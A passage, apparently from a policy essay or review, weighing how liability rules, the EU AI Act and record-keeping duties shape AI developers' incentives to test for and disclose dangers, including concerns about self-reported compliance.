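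Kierans and colleagues expect thorough records to reduce a careful company's liability, but Ramakrishnan worries that a company that investigates a danger gives evidence to future plaintiffs. The European rules discourage secrecy, since a court must presume a defect if the developer withholds relevant evidence. But a developer that never ran a test has no results to withhold, so the presumption works best where a regulation requires the test. The AI Act may not require one for a model that stays inside the company.

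The proposal to encourage good practice by capping liability, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, is less convincing because a cap would further weaken the incentive to prevent the largest accidents.

Records are also of little use if a company avoids writing down what it does not want to know. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found serious safety problems persisted in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, despite formal compliance procedures. The AI Act has a similar weakness because its most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups and researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check those reports, including figures for computing use and test results.
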